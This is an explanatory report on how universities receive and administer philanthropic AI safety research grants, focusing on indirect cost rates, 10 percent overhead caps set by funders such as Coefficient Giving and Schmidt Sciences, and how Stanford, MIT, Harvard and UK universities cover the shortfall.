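# Philanthropic AI safety grants and university funding rules

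## How universities receive research money

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems act in ways their makers did not intend. AI companies do much of this work. Outside the companies, a few philanthropic funders provide a large part of the money, some of which goes to university researchers.

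The US system for funding university research developed around government money. Universities spent about $118 billion on research and development in the 2024 financial year, and the federal government supplied 55 percent of it, according to *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Federal rules therefore shape how a university budgets a project and how much it adds for buildings and administration, even when a foundation funds the work.

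Universities classify outside research money as either sponsored awards or gifts. A sponsored award pays for a defined project and carries conditions, such as a budget, reports or deliverables. A gift carries few conditions, and a separate office usually handles it. A professor who writes a research proposal is nearly always seeking a sponsored award.

### From draft to spending

Suppose a computer science professor wants to test whether language models describe their own reasoning truthfully. The work needs a postdoctoral researcher (postdoc), a PhD student and a server full of graphics processors, the chips that run such models. The professor will be the principal investigator, who leads the project and is responsible for it.

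Universities restrict who can serve as principal investigator. Stanford University's *Proposal Preparation and Submission* (2021) generally limits the role to members of the Academic Council, roughly the professoriate, and one class of medical faculty. Anyone else needs special permission, and a professor may not serve as principal investigator in name only while somebody ineligible runs the project. Stanford's *Preparation, Review, and Submission of Sponsored Project Proposals* (1979, last revised 2015) normally requires a faculty member to lead the proposal even when a student started the research. These rules are a real constraint in a young field, where the person with the idea may well be a doctoral student or a postdoc.

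Stanford tells its researchers to allow thirty days or more for the budget. The professor approves the proposal in the university's electronic routing system, which also makes the certifications that government agencies require. The department confirms that the named staff and space are available and commits to providing any money it has promised. Both approvals should be in place ten business days before the funder's deadline. The full package must reach the Office of Sponsored Research, the central office for outside funding, five business days before the deadline, though the scientific part may remain a draft for two more days. An official there with authority to bind the university checks the proposal, signs it and sends it to the funder.

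If a funder pays less overhead than university policy requires, the professor needs a waiver, meaning the university agrees to accept the lower amount. At Stanford, the request goes to the department chair and the school dean, and then to the Dean of Research, who will consider it only in very limited circumstances, according to the university.

After a funder approves a grant, only UC San Diego's sponsored projects office may negotiate and accept the award, and a professor who receives the award letter should forward it there, according to the university's *Negotiation and Award Setup*. Negotiation may be needed because funders often offer something different from what the professor requested. For example, if a funder approves only three years of a proposed five-year project, the Stanford School of Medicine's research office works out with the professor how the aims must change and, where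 the funder's consent is needed, takes the changes back to the funder.

A research funding agreement is usually a grant, a cooperative agreement or a contract. According to Stanford University's *Award Acceptance*, grants support more than 70 percent of Stanford's sponsored projects and restrict the university much less than contracts, which resemble purchases. In a cooperative agreement with the US government, the federal agency takes a substantial part in the work.

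The university then has to review the terms, settle the budget and set up a fund, as the University of Denver's *Setting Up an Award* describes. The principal investigator can't spend anything until these steps are done. UC San Diego also requires compliance approvals first. If volunteers in the professor's study judge whether a model is being honest, these can include an ethics review for research on human subjects.

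The university employs the project's staff and generally doesn't hire them until the account is set up. It charges the award for each person's salary, plus a percentage of that salary for benefits such as health insurance and pensions. Stanford University's rate for its 2026 financial year was 27.4% for postdocs and 7.5% for graduate research assistants, according to its *Rates* (2021), a page the university updates each year. A postdoc with a salary of $80,000 would cost the project $101,920 before overhead.

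### Who legally receives the money

Legally, a research grant normally belongs to the institution rather than the researcher. The University of Houston's *Agency-University Relationship* states that federal, state and private sponsors make their awards to the university, which promises to complete the work. Authority to accept the money passes from the governing board through the president and the vice president for research to the head of the contracts office, but not to the professor. Awards to any campus of the University of California are made to a single corporation, "The Regents of the University of California".

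The arrangement protects the researcher as well as the institution. A Houston academic who runs a sponsored project without a university agreement acts as a private person. The university's liability insurance does not cover the work, its lawyers will not help in a dispute, and the academic is personally liable for claims by the sponsor or by research subjects. The academic also may not use the university's facilities, staff or name. These are one university's rules, and others differ in detail, but they show the kind of protection and support a researcher loses when a philanthropic funder pays them directly.

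### Direct costs, indirect costs and the two bases

Direct costs are expenses for a single project, such as salaries, computing and travel. Indirect costs, or overhead, are the shared costs of buildings, utilities and administration that a university cannot readily assign to one project. US universities also call these facilities and administrative (F&A) costs. MIT (2025) lists graduate stipends, postdoc pay and publication charges as direct costs, and building maintenance, data storage and compliance with federal regulations as indirect costs.

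According to the eCFR, the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations, no universal rule determines which costs are direct and which are indirect. A university must treat the same kind of cost the same way each time, so that it cannot bill the government twice. An administrator's salary is normally an indirect cost. A university may charge it directly only if the administrator's work is integral to the award, the university can tie that specific person to the award, and it does not also recover the salary as an indirect cost.

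Funders nearly always express overhead as a percentage of a base, so the amount depends on which costs the base includes. Two bases are common. Many foundations use total direct costs, which include all of a project's direct costs. The usual federal base is modified total direct costs, which exclude equipment, tuition, scholarships, rent, payments to support participants, and the part of each subaward above $50,000 (a subaward is money passed on to another institution for a share of the work). These items are excluded because they place less load on shared services. A new machine, for example, generally sits in space the university already counts as research space.

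The exclusions matter a good deal for AI research because two labs with the same computing needs can generate different overhead depending on whether they buy or rent. Under the federal definitions, a computer that costs less than $10,000 can count as a supply, which is included in the base used to calculate overhead, while a large server is equipment, which is excluded. Rented cloud computing usually counts as a service and is included, though some universities exempt it.

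Figures from *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Indirect Costs*, by Berg, a biochemist who once directed one of the US National Institutes of Health, can illustrate the professor's project. Berg takes direct costs of $300,000, including $90,000 for equipment, and an overhead rate of 55 percent. Excluding the equipment leaves a modified base of $210,000, so the overhead is $115,500. If the same rate applied to total direct costs, the overhead would be $165,000, which is $49,500 more.

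Berg's $115,500 in indirect costs equals 38.5 percent of total direct costs and 27.8 percent of the whole $415,500 award. MIT reports a similar split, with about 30 cents of each federal research dollar on its campus going to indirect costs. The same payment can therefore be 55, 38.5 or 27.8 percent, depending on the base. Comparing a foundation's limit, set as a percentage of total direct costs, with a university's federal rate requires converting both to the same base.

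### The negotiated rate

To calculate the federal rate it will propose, a university takes its shared costs for a base year, usually the most recent one with complete figures, and sorts them into pools, such as building depreciation, maintenance, libraries and departmental administration. It assigns part of each pool to research, adds those parts up and divides the sum by the modified total direct costs of all its research.

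The university then submits the proposal, with audited accounts, to either the Department of Health and Human Services or the Defense Department's Office of Naval Research, normally depending on which department has given it more money over the past three years. After review and bargaining, the university and the department agree on a negotiated rate, which generally lasts two to four years. Every federal agency must accept it unless a law, a regulation or an approved exception allows otherwise. An award normally keeps the rate that applied when it began, even if the university later negotiates a higher one.

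Overhead rates generally run from 30 to 70 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service, which relied on press accounts because no public database collects the rates. Stanford's rate for the 2026 financial year was 54.0 percent for research on campus and 28.8 percent for research off campus, which uses the university's buildings much less. At the campus rate, a grant that covers a postdoc's $101,920 in salary and benefits would also pay the university $55,037 in overhead.

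Universities may charge the government no more than 26 percent of modified total direct costs for administration, which covers central management, departmental offices, student services and the sponsored-research office. The White House budget office imposed this limit in 1991, after congressional and other investigators alleged that several universities had overcharged for overhead. A university whose administrative costs come to 31 percent of the base must find the other five points elsewhere, so even a funder that pays the full negotiated rate may not cover the full cost. The facilities part of the rate has no ceiling, and it must account for at least 28 points of Stanford's 54.0 percent. The administrative limit does not apply to independent research institutes and hospitals, which have the ten highest rates in Berg's list of the hundred largest recipients of National Institutes of Health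 money.

Several federal agencies tried in 2025 to replace negotiated overhead rates with a flat 15 percent, but courts and Congress stopped them. In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed a broad rewrite of federal grant rules, which the American Institute of Physics reports would leave overhead unchanged. The White House cannot make that rule final before mid-December 2026, according to *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026).

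Federal law does not require private foundations to pay the negotiated rate, but universities may still ask for it. The University of Michigan wants every proposal to a nonprofit sponsor to use the rate it charges federal and industry sponsors, according to *U-M’s Facilities & Administrative (F&A) Rates and Indirect Cost (IDC) Policies*. When a sponsor limits overhead, the university may record as its own contribution to the project the under-recovery, which is the difference between what its rate would bring in and what the sponsor pays.

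### Full economic costing in the United Kingdom

British universities first calculate a project's full economic cost, then work out what share the funder will pay. The full economic cost includes new staff and travel, as well as part of the professor's existing salary, the use of buildings and a share of central services. Universities generally charge for buildings and central services at a set rate per full-time researcher per year, so an extra postdoc raises the overhead but a large computing bill does not. UK Research and Innovation, the body that distributes most public research grants, normally pays 80 percent of the full economic cost, though it pays for some items in full. On a £500,000 project at the standard share, it pays £400,000 and the university must find the other £100,000.

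### The funders of AI safety research

Five funders matter most for academics in AI safety. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the field's largest philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes mostly small grants, many to individuals. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI models and funds outside research. The US National Science Foundation, a federal agency, funds basic research in most fields outside medicine, including computer science.

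The terms of philanthropic grants can conflict with university practice. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overhead to 10 percent of total direct costs, while the federal formula yields 38.5 percent in Berg's example. Many safety grants run for a year or two, while an American PhD commonly takes five years or more. Some funders pay researchers directly or through a nonprofit, but universities expect to receive the money themselves. Professors who would prefer a government grant on the usual terms will find few programmes that fund AI safety research.

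## The 10 percent limit on overhead and who pays the rest

### Coefficient Giving's rule

Coefficient Giving pays indirect costs at universities and community colleges only up to 10 percent of a project's total direct costs. Its policy sets no percentage for other kinds of organisation.

Coefficient Giving calculates the 10 percent limit from direct costs. In its example, a university may request $110 with $10 of overhead, because the direct costs are $100, but may not request $100 with $10 of overhead, because $10 is about 11 percent of the remaining $90. Overhead can therefore make up at most one eleventh of the whole award, or about $90,900 of a $1 million grant.

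The rule has become stricter for projects that involve more than one institution. In April 2024, Open Philanthropy's policy had the same limit and example but did not mention subgrants. By July 2026, the funder, renamed Coefficient Giving, had added a sentence that bars the main grantee from charging overhead on money it passes to subgrantees or subcontractors.

Suppose a university leads a project with $500,000 of direct costs and passes $200,000 of that to a partner. Under the 2024 wording, it could claim 10 percent of the full amount, or $50,000. It can now claim 10 percent of the $300,000 it keeps, or $30,000. Two institutions can no longer both collect overhead on the same dollar, but the lead university still has to draw up an agreement with the partner and check the partner's spending. On federal grants, the lead university can recover something for that work by applying its negotiated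 rate to the first $50,000 of each subaward. At a rate of 59 percent, that would bring in $29,500.

### Other funders with similar limits

Several funders with links to Open Philanthropy or AI safety adopted the same limit. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, told applicants in 2022 that it would copy Open Philanthropy's policy. GiveWell, the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began, set a maximum of 10 percent of total direct costs for universities and community colleges in its *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2023). Giving What We Can, which runs a donation platform, uses similar wording but also applies the limit to other organisations when it funds a particular project.

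AI safety programmes later set the same limit. OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* limited overhead on its 2024 academic grants to colleges and universities to 10 percent of total direct costs. The Cooperative AI Foundation allowed 10 percent of direct costs in its *Research Grants 2025* (2025). Its median grant had been close to £150,000, of which a university could keep at most about £13,600 as overhead. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies, also pays overhead of up to 10 percent of direct research costs under its 2026 call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*.

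Schmidt Sciences, the research philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, also limits overhead to 10 percent, but of the whole award rather than of direct costs. A $1 million award can include up to $100,000 of overhead, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). That is 11.1 percent of direct costs. On $500,000 of direct costs, a university could collect $55,556 in overhead from Schmidt Sciences, compared with $50,000 from Coefficient Giving, so a budget that meets Schmidt Sciences' limit can exceed Coefficient Giving's.

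The limit covers large grants as well as small ones. The 2026 Schmidt Sciences call offers awards that can reach $5 million or more. A separate Schmidt programme on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, offers $300,000 to $1 million with the same 10 percent limit, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026). Schmidt Sciences also joined the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in a 2026 call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. The call states the 10 percent limit only for projects that Schmidt Sciences funds. Applicants may therefore not know their overhead terms until a partner selects their project.

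Funders that share the 10 percent limit may have chosen it independently. Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundation Indirect Cost Policies* (2023) shows that Schmidt Futures, an earlier Schmidt philanthropy, already allowed 10 percent of the total grant in October 2023, so Schmidt Sciences may have kept that rule. Low overhead is also common among foundations that have nothing to do with AI. About half of the nearly ninety funders in University of Washington's *Non-Profit Sponsor Facilities and Administrative (F&A) Rates* typically pay none, and fewer than a quarter pay more than 10 percent. Some large foundations allow more. Carnegie Mellon lists limits of 20 percent for the Simons and Sloan foundations, which fund a great deal of basic science, and 29 percent for the MacArthur Foundation.

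AI safety funders have not always limited overhead to 10 percent. The Future of Life Institute, which ran an early grant programme for AI safety research, allowed 15 percent, according to its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015). If a university objected, the institute offered to help the applicant find another organisation to administer the grant.

OpenAI's overhead terms vary by programme. For its grants on AI and mental health, which ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, OpenAI (2025) allowed all reasonable indirect costs consistent with the recipient's own policies and stated no percentage. OpenAI's *EMEA Youth and Wellbeing Grant*, which covers Europe, the Middle East and Africa, has similar language. But OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) limits overhead to 10 percent of each grant.

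### What the limit costs on a $500,000 project

MIT's negotiated rate was 59 percent in March 2025, according to *Executive Vice President and Treasurer Glen Shor discusses MIT's financial strategy*, an interview in The Tech, the university's student newspaper. Suppose a professor at a university with that rate plans a project with $500,000 of direct costs. Of this, $400,000 counts as modified total direct costs, and the other $100,000 is for items that the federal base excludes, such as tuition and servers.

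At the university's rate, overhead is 59 percent of $400,000, or $236,000. Coefficient Giving would pay 10 percent of $500,000, or $50,000, leaving $186,000 of overhead unrecovered. The project costs $736,000 by the university's accounting, and the funder's $550,000 covers about 75 percent of it.

The gap depends heavily on what the professor buys. If the project spent all $500,000 on staff and rented computing, the full amount would be in the federal base, the 59 percent rate would imply $295,000 in overhead, and the gap would be $245,000. If $300,000 went to servers that count as equipment, only $200,000 would remain in the base, and the gap would shrink to $68,000. With about $85,000 in the base, the gap would disappear, since 59 percent of that is the $50,000 in overhead that the grant pays. On paper, at least, a university can therefore lose much less by accepting a grant for hardware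 at 10 percent than by accepting one for postdocs.

The 10 percent limit reduces what the university receives, but it leaves the researcher more of a fixed award to spend. If the award is $550,000 and overhead is charged on every project cost, the researcher has $500,000 to spend on the project at 10 percent overhead. At 59 percent, the researcher has about $346,000 ($550,000 divided by 1.59), and the other $204,000 goes to the university.

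The researcher's advantage depends on who fills the gap:

| Arrangement for a $550,000 award | Direct costs of the project | Overhead the funder pays | Overhead still missing | Net research money for the professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder pays the full 59 percent | $346,000 | $204,000 | None | $346,000 |
| Funder pays 10 percent, university absorbs the gap | $500,000 | $50,000 | $245,000 | $500,000 |
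| Funder pays 10 percent, professor fills the gap from other research money | $500,000 | $50,000 | $245,000 | $255,000 |

In the last case, the professor runs a $500,000 project but gives up $245,000 that could have paid for other research. This professor would be better off if the funder paid full overhead out of the same award, which would leave $346,000 for the project. The limit still benefits professors who have to contribute less than about $154,000, the difference between the two project budgets. This comparison assumes that the funder would not increase its award to cover full overhead. If it did, any professor whose university asked for a contribution would prefer full overhead.

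When a grant limits overhead to 10 percent, many universities pay much of the remaining overhead from their own funds. Universities are already the second-largest funder of academic research, according to *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures* (2025), a report from the National Education Association, a US teachers' union.

### Universities that accept a published limit

Stanford's policy is to charge its negotiated overhead rate on every outside project, but it keeps a list of funders and programmes already approved for lower overhead. If a funder isn't on the list, the professor can send the university a link to the funder's policy. According to Stanford's *Indirect (F&A) Cost Waivers*, the university may accept a limit if the funder has an official, written and public policy that it applies consistently, or if a public call for proposals makes the limit a condition of the programme. Stanford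 will not normally reduce its overhead just because a funder wants to pay less on a particular award.

A short public statement like Coefficient Giving's therefore helps an applicant considerably. If a funder offered Stanford 10 percent in a private email, the professor would have to seek a special exception from the Dean of Research, but publishing the same limit for all universities and sticking to it can avoid that step. At Stanford's campus rate of 54 percent, the $500,000 project would generate $216,000 of overhead, so accepting the limit would cost the university $166,000.

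The funder also has to apply its limit consistently. Stanford reserves the right to charge a funder a higher rate on later projects and renewals if it learns that the funder has paid that rate to another recipient. A funder that makes an exception for one university could thus lose its low rate at another. The University of Utah likewise accepts a foundation's published limit only if the foundation applies it to all similar agreements, regardless of recipient. Many foundations would have trouble meeting this requirement. Carnegie Mellon University warns its staff that foundations often have no consistent policy and may decide differently from grant to grant.

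When a project needs a special exception, Stanford weighs the cost to the university against the chance that the professor will lose the award. It may also consider fairness to colleagues whose grants carry full overhead, and whether the funder can afford to pay more. Stanford also gives weight to junior faculty and to work in new directions that could not yet attract ordinary peer-reviewed grants, and these criteria favour AI safety researchers.

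UC Santa Cruz, a University of California campus, is more accommodating and typically grants a waiver when a nonprofit has an established public policy on overhead, according to its *Exceptions to standard indirect cost recovery*. The sponsored projects office handles the waiver without involving the professor, who may not negotiate a lower rate. If the funder has no public policy, the office asks an authorised representative to confirm both the rate and the base in writing. A funder that suggests a range of 12 to 15 percent must pay 15 percent.

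Without such confirmation, UC Santa Cruz charges its negotiated rate unless the professor can justify a campus waiver. To get one, the professor must show that the award is a seed grant of $30,000 or less that may attract further money, that it serves campus or community priorities, or that the sponsor is contributing something else, such as equipment. The lowest rate the campus normally grants in these cases is 10 percent of modified total direct costs. That would be $40,000 on the $500,000 project, $10,000 less than Coefficient Giving pays.

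Other public universities have similar rules. The University of Washington accepts a nonprofit's overhead policy if it appears on the nonprofit's website, in the official programme announcement or on an approved application form. The University of Minnesota normally charges nonprofits 10 percent of total direct costs, the same as Coefficient Giving's maximum. If a nonprofit publishes a different policy, the university follows it if the professor's college approves a waiver.

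Under the Stanford, Santa Cruz and Washington rules, a professor whose funder qualifies does not have to replace the missing overhead. Even when it waives overhead, Stanford collects a separate infrastructure charge on spending from nonfederal projects.

### How MIT fills the gap

MIT does not waive or reduce overhead on any sponsored project. MIT's *Under-recovery of F&A Costs* explains that the buildings and staff cost the same whether or not a funder pays for them, so the money has to come from somewhere else. In the example, someone at MIT has to find $186,000 from another source.

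The professor works with the administrator of the department, laboratory or centre that will run the project to request under-recovery money before submitting the proposal. The department head reviews the request, and the department tracks the spending once the project begins. The money comes from a central MIT allocation and the department's own resources.

Until 2023, this process was harder because professors might have to ask several offices for contributions. *Changes to under-recovery administration* (Barnhart, Shor and Zuber, 2023) announced that MIT would give departments a central budget for this purpose and let them decide how to use it. Barnhart, Shor and Zuber, then MIT's provost, treasurer and vice president for research, called the change an experiment and said it came with a significant increase in central funding. The Sloan School of Management chose to use its own money instead.

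For a professor whose department agrees, the result is much like a waiver in that the project gets its full $500,000 and the professor pays nothing. But the department now has a budget to manage, and the $186,000 it commits to one AI safety project cannot go to a colleague's foundation grant. MIT intends the central allocation for faculty, though deans may make exceptions, so a research scientist with a good proposal may have a harder time getting the money than a professor would.

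When the Trump administration proposed limiting federal overhead, MIT warned in *A Message on the Trump Administration Proposal on Indirect Costs* that it would need a similar process for federal awards, with a source of overhead money for each one, and would have to limit how many it accepted. Each foundation grant that pays 10 percent overhead also uses up some of a finite budget, so a very successful department could win more of these grants than it can afford to accept.

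MIT's central budget now faces lasting pressure of about $300 million a year, according to MIT's *Next steps on financial pressures*. One cause is a rise in the federal tax on its endowment from 1.4 to 8 percent. Another is a 16 percent fall in direct research activity on campus charged to federal grants, which reduces the overhead MIT receives, according to *Clarity and additional context on MIT’s financials* (2026), a letter to the editor in The Tech. Philanthropic grants can replace the lost direct funding, but with overhead limited to 10 percent, they replace little of the overhead that came with it.

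### Harvard's recovery plan

Harvard asks the professor to find part of the overhead that a grant doesn't cover. Under a pilot rule in place since November 2025, grants from foundations and other nonprofits must include overhead of at least 15 percent of all budget items except capital equipment, according to Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs*. If a funder offers more, Harvard takes the higher rate. The rule covers the Faculty of Arts and Sciences and the engineering school, where Harvard's computer scientists work.

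On $500,000 of direct costs with no equipment, the minimum is $75,000. Coefficient Giving pays $50,000, so the professor needs a plan to recover $25,000. If the budget included $100,000 of equipment, the minimum would apply to only $400,000 and come to $60,000, which would leave $10,000 to recover.

The 15 percent minimum is still far below the 68.5 percent of modified total direct costs that Harvard asks companies to pay. At that rate, the original example would generate $274,000 in overhead. The funder would cover $50,000 and the professor $25,000, so Harvard would still forgo about $199,000. A Harvard professor who finds $25,000 to secure a $550,000 grant is therefore well below the break-even point and gains from the limit, though less than a colleague at Stanford.

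The professor can recover the money in several ways:

- **Charge academic-year salary to the grant.** Harvard normally pays professors' salaries during the academic year. If the grant pays $25,000 of a professor's salary and benefits, it frees that amount in the faculty's budget. Supplemental pay doesn't count, because the faculty's budget wouldn't have covered it.
- **Charge other costs that the faculty would otherwise pay.** These include administrative salaries, office supplies, printing and rent. The funder must allow them, and the budget must explain how they benefit the project.
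- **Use the professor's discretionary money.** This often comes from the start-up account that a university gives a new professor to build a research group. Gift and endowment funds are generally not available for this purpose unless their terms allow it.
- **Ask for a full or partial waiver.** Harvard FAS's *FAS Indirect Cost (IDC) Shortfall Recovery Process* treats this as a last resort.

A professor may also combine these methods, and the choice determines who pays. If the award is fixed at $550,000, charging $25,000 of salary to it leaves $475,000 for the rest of the project. If the funder is willing to enlarge the award, it can pay the difference without breaking its own overhead rule. The salary adds to direct costs and so slightly raises the dollar amount of the 15 percent minimum, so the professor must add $26,316 of salary rather than $25,000. The award grows to about $579,000, and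 the full $500,000 remains available for the original work.

Discretionary money is simpler to arrange, but Harvard may take it sooner than a professor expects. Harvard collects it once a year, around June or July, in proportion to how much of the award the funder has committed by then. If the funder commits the whole award at the start, Harvard takes all $25,000 at the end of the first financial year, even if the research will run for three years. Professors can get part of the money back if they spend less than planned, but not if they move to another university.

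The size of the gap determines who reviews a waiver request. The research administration office gives a quick review to gaps of $5,000 or less. It consults the faculty's chief research administration officer on gaps of up to $50,000, and the dean's office, which must authorise the waiver, on larger ones. If a project buys no equipment, a 10 percent limit leaves a gap of 5 percent of direct costs, so a $100,000 project gets the quick review and the dean's office becomes involved once direct costs exceed $1 million. Equipment makes the gap smaller because the funder pays overhead on it and Harvard's minimum excludes it.

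In the larger cases, Harvard FAS considers the professor's available start-up and discretionary money, earlier requests, the funder's rules and the proposed budget. A professor with plenty of start-up or discretionary money will probably have to use it. Because earlier requests count, a professor who relies on several foundations with a 10 percent limit may find each waiver harder to get than the last.

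Some awards are exempt, including fellowships, student support, sabbatical awards and grants for construction or equipment. A professor's research grant does not count as student support just because it pays a PhD student. Harvard FAS also exempts early-career awards if the funder designed the opportunity specifically for early-career researchers and the professor received a PhD within the past ten years and does not have tenure when applying. A new assistant professor who wins a general AI safety grant still needs a recovery plan, because the grant was not designed specifically for early-career researchers.

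### When the funder is a company

The same 10 percent limit can be much harder to accept from a company. OpenAI's 2026 grants on teenagers and AI come from its for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, not from the OpenAI Foundation. If Harvard handled one as a sponsored award, the expected overhead rate would be 68.5 percent of modified total direct costs. A project with the same $500,000 budget would then generate $274,000 of overhead, of which OpenAI would pay at most $55,556. The professor would have to recover about $218,000, nearly nine times the $25,000 they would have to recover with a Coefficient Giving grant.

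Stanford won't consider an overhead waiver for any for-profit funder, even one that has clearly published its limit. It also doesn't give advance approval to nonprofits set up as arms of companies, and considers them case by case. UC Santa Cruz generally refuses waivers for companies too, with narrow exceptions such as fellowship programmes. OpenAI's mental health grants avoid the problem by allowing overhead under the recipient's own policies. Companies can also give the money as a gift, and universities apply different charges to gifts.

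### British universities

In the United Kingdom, the gap depends on how a funder treats costs that universities calculate separately from the start. Schmidt Sciences accepts both directly incurred and allocated staff salaries, which in British budgets means it will pay for new staff and part of the lead professor's existing salary.

Suppose a British project has a full economic cost of £500,000, made up of £300,000 for new staff, computing and travel, £50,000 for the professor's time, and £150,000 for buildings and central services. If Schmidt Sciences pays the first £350,000 and adds overhead equal to 10 percent of the whole award, it contributes about £389,000 and the university pays the remaining £111,000. UK Research and Innovation, at its standard 80 percent, would pay £400,000 and leave the university to pay £100,000. The two grants could therefore cost a British university almost the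 same amount.

The gap widens if a funder won't pay the professor's existing salary. With overhead limited to 10 percent of direct costs, the funder would then pay £330,000 and leave £170,000 uncovered. The gap is also wider for research that needs many people, because British universities charge more for buildings and central services when a project has more researchers.

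## Arguments over how much overhead a funder should pay

A university that accepts a grant with 10 percent overhead has to find the rest of its shared costs elsewhere. The case for a low cap rests on four premises:

1. An extra project adds less to a university's shared costs than the average overhead rate charges for it.
2. A dollar of overhead does less for the funder's aim than a dollar of research.
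3. Universities will accept a low cap if the funder publishes it and applies it consistently.
4. The cap does not change who applies.

If all four claims are true, a funder that pays more overhead gets less research and nothing in return. The evidence is strongest for the claim that universities will accept a cap, and weakest for the claim that a cap doesn't change the pool of applicants.

### A study of 42,007 awards

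*The Distribution of Indirect Cost Recovery in Academic Research*, by Graddy-Reed, Feldman and colleagues, examined overhead on individual awards, whereas most earlier research compared universities. The researchers obtained confidential records from four US universities, public and private. Each had a medical school and was nearly always among the country's thirty largest in science and engineering research. After removing training grants, clinical trials and extreme values, the researchers had 42,007 awards active between 2003 and 2012.

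An award's effective rate is the overhead paid as a percentage of all the project's direct costs. The four universities' negotiated rates averaged 54 percent over the period. Because a negotiated rate applies only to modified total direct costs, which exclude some direct costs, an award's effective rate can be lower than the negotiated rate even when the sponsor pays all the overhead the university asks for.

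| Sponsor | Awards | Average effective rate | Awards below the negotiated rate | Average overhead per award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 31,127 | 41.2 percent | 73 percent | $163,650 |
| Companies | 3,589 | 34.3 percent | 75 percent | $43,214 |
| Nonprofits | 7,291 | 9.8 percent | 95 percent | $17,688 |

The raw gap in overhead rates between federal and nonprofit sponsors is 31.4 percentage points. Nonprofit awards are also smaller and shorter, but when Graddy-Reed and colleagues ran a regression adjusting for field, university, start date, length, direct costs and other factors, the gap was still 28.4 points. Nearly all of it therefore reflects what nonprofits pay for comparable projects rather than which kinds of project they choose. The adjusted gap between federal sponsors and companies was only 6.2 points.

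These data are old, with the newest awards dating from 2012, three years before the Future of Life Institute's early grant programme for AI safety. Biology makes up 64 percent of the sample and computer science 3 percent. Even so, the average nonprofit rate is almost exactly the 10 percent that Coefficient Giving pays now, and nonprofit rates hardly changed during the decade studied.

### What an extra project costs a university

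A negotiated overhead rate is an average that includes the cost of libraries, roofs and payroll systems, which would be much the same without any one project. A two-year grant for a postdoc doesn't make a university build anything, but over a longer period, enough such grants fill a building and require another person in the contracts office.

*Indirect Cost Rates and Recovery* (2026) is a report by the consultancy Attain Partners for two associations of research universities. It found that administrative costs averaged 39.6 percent of modified total direct costs at universities with up to $100 million of research a year, and 32.1 percent at those with $400 million or more. Larger research programmes seem to spread their administrative costs over more research.

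At these average costs, a university with a $400 million research base spends about $89 million more on administration than one with a $100 million base, or roughly 30 cents for each extra dollar of research. That is below the average cost but three times what a 10 percent cap pays, and it excludes the cost of buildings. The figure is only indicative, because it comes from comparing different universities rather than following one as it grows, and because the associations that commissioned the report want higher reimbursement.

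The premise holds up better for AI safety research than for most science, because much of the work needs people and rented computing but little laboratory space. Suppose $200,000 of a $500,000 project goes to a cloud computing company. At MIT's 59 percent rate, that bill can add $118,000 of overhead, although the company houses, powers and cools the machines. Buying large servers for the same sum would add no overhead, even though the university would have to look after them.

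Graddy-Reed and colleagues found a similar mismatch between fields. Computer science and mathematics projects had the highest effective overhead rates, at 46 percent, though these fields appear to need less from a university than chemistry or engineering. One explanation is that laboratory scientists buy more equipment, which federal rules exclude from the costs on which overhead is charged. If shared costs are otherwise similar, overhead from computer science grants helps pay for laboratories in other fields.

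Stanford's rate for off-campus research, 28.8 percent, gives a rough idea of a fairer rate for safety research that makes little use of university buildings. Overhead at that rate would be $144,000 on the whole $500,000 project, or $86,400 (about 17 percent of total direct costs) if it were charged only on the $300,000 that does not go to cloud computing. Both figures are probably a little low for a project whose staff have desks on campus. There is therefore a good argument for charging safety projects less than the full campus rate, but it does not justify a rate as low as 10 percent.

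### What a dollar of overhead buys

A low cap on overhead lets a funder with a fixed budget pay for more research. If a funder has $10 million to spend and pays 10 percent overhead, $9.09 million goes to direct costs. At 30 percent, $7.69 million does. The lower cap buys about 18 percent more research, so the higher rate is worth paying only if it makes the research at least that much more valuable, for instance by attracting better applicants.

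However, the extra research still needs the services that overhead pays for, including the office that negotiates the agreement, the ethics review and the network the project runs on. If a university responds to low overhead recovery by cutting staff in its contracts office, the professor may wait longer to start work, which matters a good deal on a one-year grant.

A university can also protect these services and cut something else. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2000 report from the White House science office, which warned that lower federal overhead payments would often just shift costs to universities. Universities would then likely do less research, spend less on other parts of education, or raise tuition.

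How much this matters depends on the funder's goals. A funder whose only aim is to reduce risks from AI may reasonably prefer that a university's general funds pay for the contracts office, since little of that money would otherwise have gone to AI safety. A funder that also wants strong universities has to consider what the university loses. The premise is therefore plausible, within limits, for a funder with one narrow cause, but much weaker as a principle for everyone who pays for research.

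### Whether universities accept a published cap

When the US National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, tried to cut its own overhead payments, it cited an analysis of 72 universities (NIH, 2025). Of these, 67 were willing to take grants that paid no overhead. Harvard required 15 percent and the California Institute of Technology 20 percent. Only MIT, the University of Michigan and the University of Alabama at Birmingham refused anything below their federal rate. Even such a refusal need not stop a grant, because MIT accepts foundation money and covers the shortfall from its own budget.

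Universities accept low caps, but so far only on a small part of their research. The averages in the study by Graddy-Reed and colleagues imply that nonprofits made 17 percent of the awards but supplied less than 7 percent of the money. A university that accepts 10 percent overhead on $7 of every $100 might not accept it on $30.

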